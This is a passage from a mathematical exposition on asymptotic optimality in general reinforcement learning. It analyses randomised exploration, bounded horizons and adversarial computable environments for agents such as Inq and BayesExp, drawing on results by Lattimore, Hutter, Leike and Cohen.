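Cohen and colleagues need a bounded horizon because they prove only that Inq's predictions become accurate over any fixed number of steps $k$. Suppose the agent's error at step $t$ about the next $k$ steps were $k/t$, up to a maximum of 1. For each fixed $k$ the error goes to zero, and at step one million it is about 0.00004 for the next 44 steps. But the error about the next $t$ steps is always 1, and under quadratic discounting those steps carry half the total weight of future rewards.

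Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would not be strongly optimal with an unbounded horizon. They also "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. If they are right, a computable environment and a bounded horizon are the least we have to assume. They prove neither suspicion, and in 2019 they listed both as questions for future work.

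The environments $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$ let us examine the two suspicions separately. Consider first an agent that decides independently at each step whether to explore, with a probability $p_t$ that falls to zero. If a block has to last at least $c\ln t$ steps, for some fixed $c > 0$, the chance of completing one that starts at step $t$ is at most about

$$p_t^{\,c\ln t} = t^{-c\ln(1/p_t)} .$$

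As $p_t$ falls, the exponent eventually drops below −2 and stays there. The chances of completing each block then have a finite sum, so by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma the agent completes only finitely many blocks. With $p_t = 1/\ln t$, the chance of completing a 14-step block at step one million is about $10^{-16}$.

If the required length $L_t$ grows more slowly than $\ln t$, the agent can use $p_t = t^{-1/(2L_t)}$. This still goes to zero, but the chance of completing a block is about $t^{-1/2}$, so the agent completes infinitely many. Independent exploration can therefore cover the horizon if and only if the horizon grows more slowly than $\ln t$. Even the subgeometric agent's horizon is well beyond this limit, since at step one million half its weight lies more than a thousand steps ahead.

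Inq runs into the same obstacle. Its total exploration probability goes to zero whatever the discount function, because that half of the proof concerns only information. Suppose Inq has quadratic discounting, considers only $\hat\mu$ and the versions of $\hat\nu$, and gives $\hat\mu$ a prior probability of 3/4. Its Bayes-optimal action in $\hat\mu$ is up throughout the first third of any long block, since the reward is too unlikely to justify finishing the test. To complete a long block from step $s$, Inq must therefore explore at least $s/3$ times in a row. Once its exploration probability stays below 1/2, the chance of this is less than $2^{-s/3}$. These chances have a finite sum, so Inq completes only finitely many long blocks in $\hat\mu$. If $T$ is late enough, Inq very probably never finds the reward in $\hat\nu$, and its gap stays close to 1/8 or higher. The first suspicion is therefore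 correct in this class, and Inq fails even the weak standard.

### A random run that the agent can abandon

The second suspicion does not follow, because an agent does not have to make a new decision at every step. For example, an agent with quadratic discounting can play up by default and start a run of downs with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. During a run, it returns to up with probability $\lambda_t/t$ at each step, where $\lambda_t = \log_2\log_2 t$. If it ever receives a reward of 1, it plays down from then on.

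At step one million, $\lambda_t$ is about 4.3. The agent abandons a run with probability about four in a million per step, but a run starting there has a 5% chance of lasting another million steps. In general, a run from step $t$ becomes a long block with probability close to $1/\log_2 t$. Whenever the agent is playing up at step $2^k$, it has an even chance of starting a run before step $2^{k+1}$, and that run becomes a long block with probability about $1/k$. The sum of $1/k$ is infinite, so by the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma the agent completes infinitely many long blocks.

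Its gap in $\hat\mu$ nevertheless goes to zero. Even in the middle of a run, the agent expects to spend only a small share of its horizon on downs, and the gap is at most about

$$\frac{1}{4+2\lambda_t} .$$

This is 0.08 at step one million and reaches 0.04 only around step $10^{308}$, but it does converge to zero. In every version of $\hat\nu$, the agent finds the reward with probability 1 and plays optimally afterwards. It is therefore strongly optimal in all the environments that the proof of part 3 uses, whereas no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in all of them. If we fixed the agent's coin tosses in advance, the average gap in $\hat\mu$ would again return to about 1/16 or more after every long block.

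The agent avoids the logarithmic limit because its chance of playing one more down during a run approaches 1 instead of 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ this would lose far too much reward, because each down carries a tenth of the remaining weight. When the horizon is a million steps long, one more down loses almost no reward, and the agent only has to make it unlikely that a run lasts for a sizeable share of the horizon.

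So far-sightedness doesn't remove the advantage of randomising, and the locked rewards in part 3 neither support nor refute the general suspicion. In other computable environments, the lock may require a complicated sequence of actions instead of a run of downs, and the agent would have to predict accurately over a horizon that keeps lengthening. The calculation shows only that a proof of impossibility would have to use different environments.

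### An environment that runs the agent's own program

For computable agents, the impossibility is much easier to prove, and randomness does not get around it. Part 2 of Theorem 8 takes any computable deterministic policy $\pi$ and uses the environment

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t \ne \pi(h_{<t}),\\ 0 & \text{if } a_t = \pi(h_{<t}). \end{cases}$$

The environment is computable because its program can run $\pi$. The policy earns nothing at any step, while another could earn 1 at every step, so the gap is 1 after every history, under any discount function. Lattimore and Hutter credit the idea to Shane Legg's earlier work on sequence prediction.

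They left open whether a computable stochastic policy could be weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues later wrote, without giving details, that a simple modification of the argument covers stochastic policies.

The environment can't predict the agent's coin tosses, but it can compute the probability of each action and reward the less likely one. This comparison can fail when the two actions are almost equally likely, because a program that can compute a probability to any accuracy may never be able to determine whether it is exactly 1/2. The environment can avoid this by estimating, to within 0.01, the probability that the agent chooses up. It rewards up if the estimate is at most 1/2, and down otherwise.

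After every history, the agent then chooses the rewarded action with probability at most 0.51, so its value is at most 0.51. An agent that knew the environment could earn 1 at every step. The gap is always at least 0.49, so the agent fails all three standards, as well as AIQI's standard for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.49. With ten actions the agent can do even worse, because its least likely action has probability at most 1/10 and the environment can keep its value close to that.

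The argument covers any program that uses coin tosses and, with probability 1, eventually chooses an action. The environment can run the program on longer and longer sequences of tosses until those on which it has chosen an action account for at least 99% of the probability. This lets the environment estimate the program's action probabilities accurately enough without using any randomness of its own. Lattimore and Hutter's open question therefore has a negative answer.

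A computable agent can still halve its loss by randomising. The deterministic agent earns 0, while one that chooses between two actions with equal probability can earn 1/2. But this gain comes from being unpredictable, and no further unpredictability brings the agent closer to the optimal value of 1.

### Answers that settle eventually

An environment can exploit an agent in this way only if it can compute the agent's actions. Leike and Hutter therefore looked for an agent just outside the computable ones. They argue that an idealised agent has no practical use unless it is at least limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce successive estimates of each action that eventually settle on the right one.

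BayesExp is probably not limit-computable, because it follows policies that are exactly optimal under its beliefs. Choosing an exactly optimal action requires determining whether two actions have equal value or one is very slightly better, and increasingly accurate estimates of the two values may never settle this.

Leike and Hutter replace these policies with approximate ones. When their agent seeks reward at step $t$, it uses a policy whose expected value is within $2^{-t}$ of the best. When it explores, it uses a policy whose expected information gain is within $\varepsilon_t/2$ of the best. The loss of at most $2^{-t}$ vanishes over time, and the rule for when to explore stays the same, so exploration still takes up a vanishing share of the agent's time. They prove that this agent is limit-computable and weakly optimal in all computable stochastic environments, under the same kind of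 horizon condition as BayesExp and with a computable threshold.

This agent is deterministic, so limit-computability is enough to meet the weak standard without randomness. But limit-computability doesn't give us an agent we can run. If we run the program for a fixed time at each step and act on its latest guess, we get a computable policy, and by part 2 there is an environment in which that policy earns nothing. Allowing more computing time at each step changes which environment this is, but there is always one.

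### Leaving the hostile environment out

The remaining option is to use a smaller class of environments. Cohen and colleagues note that Inq is computable if its class is finite, and perhaps for any class whose members a program can recognise. Lattimore and Hutter need only a class that a program can list and a source of random bits. The environment that runs the agent's own program is still computable, but it is not in such a class. No program can list exactly the computable environments. If one could, Lattimore and Hutter's exploring policy would be a computable stochastic policy that is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment, which the argument above rules out.

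How much we lose by excluding this environment depends on whether anything like it exists. Lattimore and Hutter note that it is about as complex as the agent itself, and they doubt that the world is generally so adversarial. They make an exception for environments that contain other learning agents. An opponent that models the agent well enough could act as this environment does. The agent would then need a larger class to cope, which could lead to an unbounded arms race in complexity.

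In a finite class of deterministic environments, the optimistic agent of Sunehag and Hutter does not need randomness. In infinite classes, randomness can make a difference even for agents we can program. For example, a short program can list the original environment $\mu$ and all versions of $\nu$. The agent that explores with probability $t^{-1/3}$ is strongly optimal in this class for $\gamma = 0.9$, and it needs only a few lines of code and a source of random numbers.
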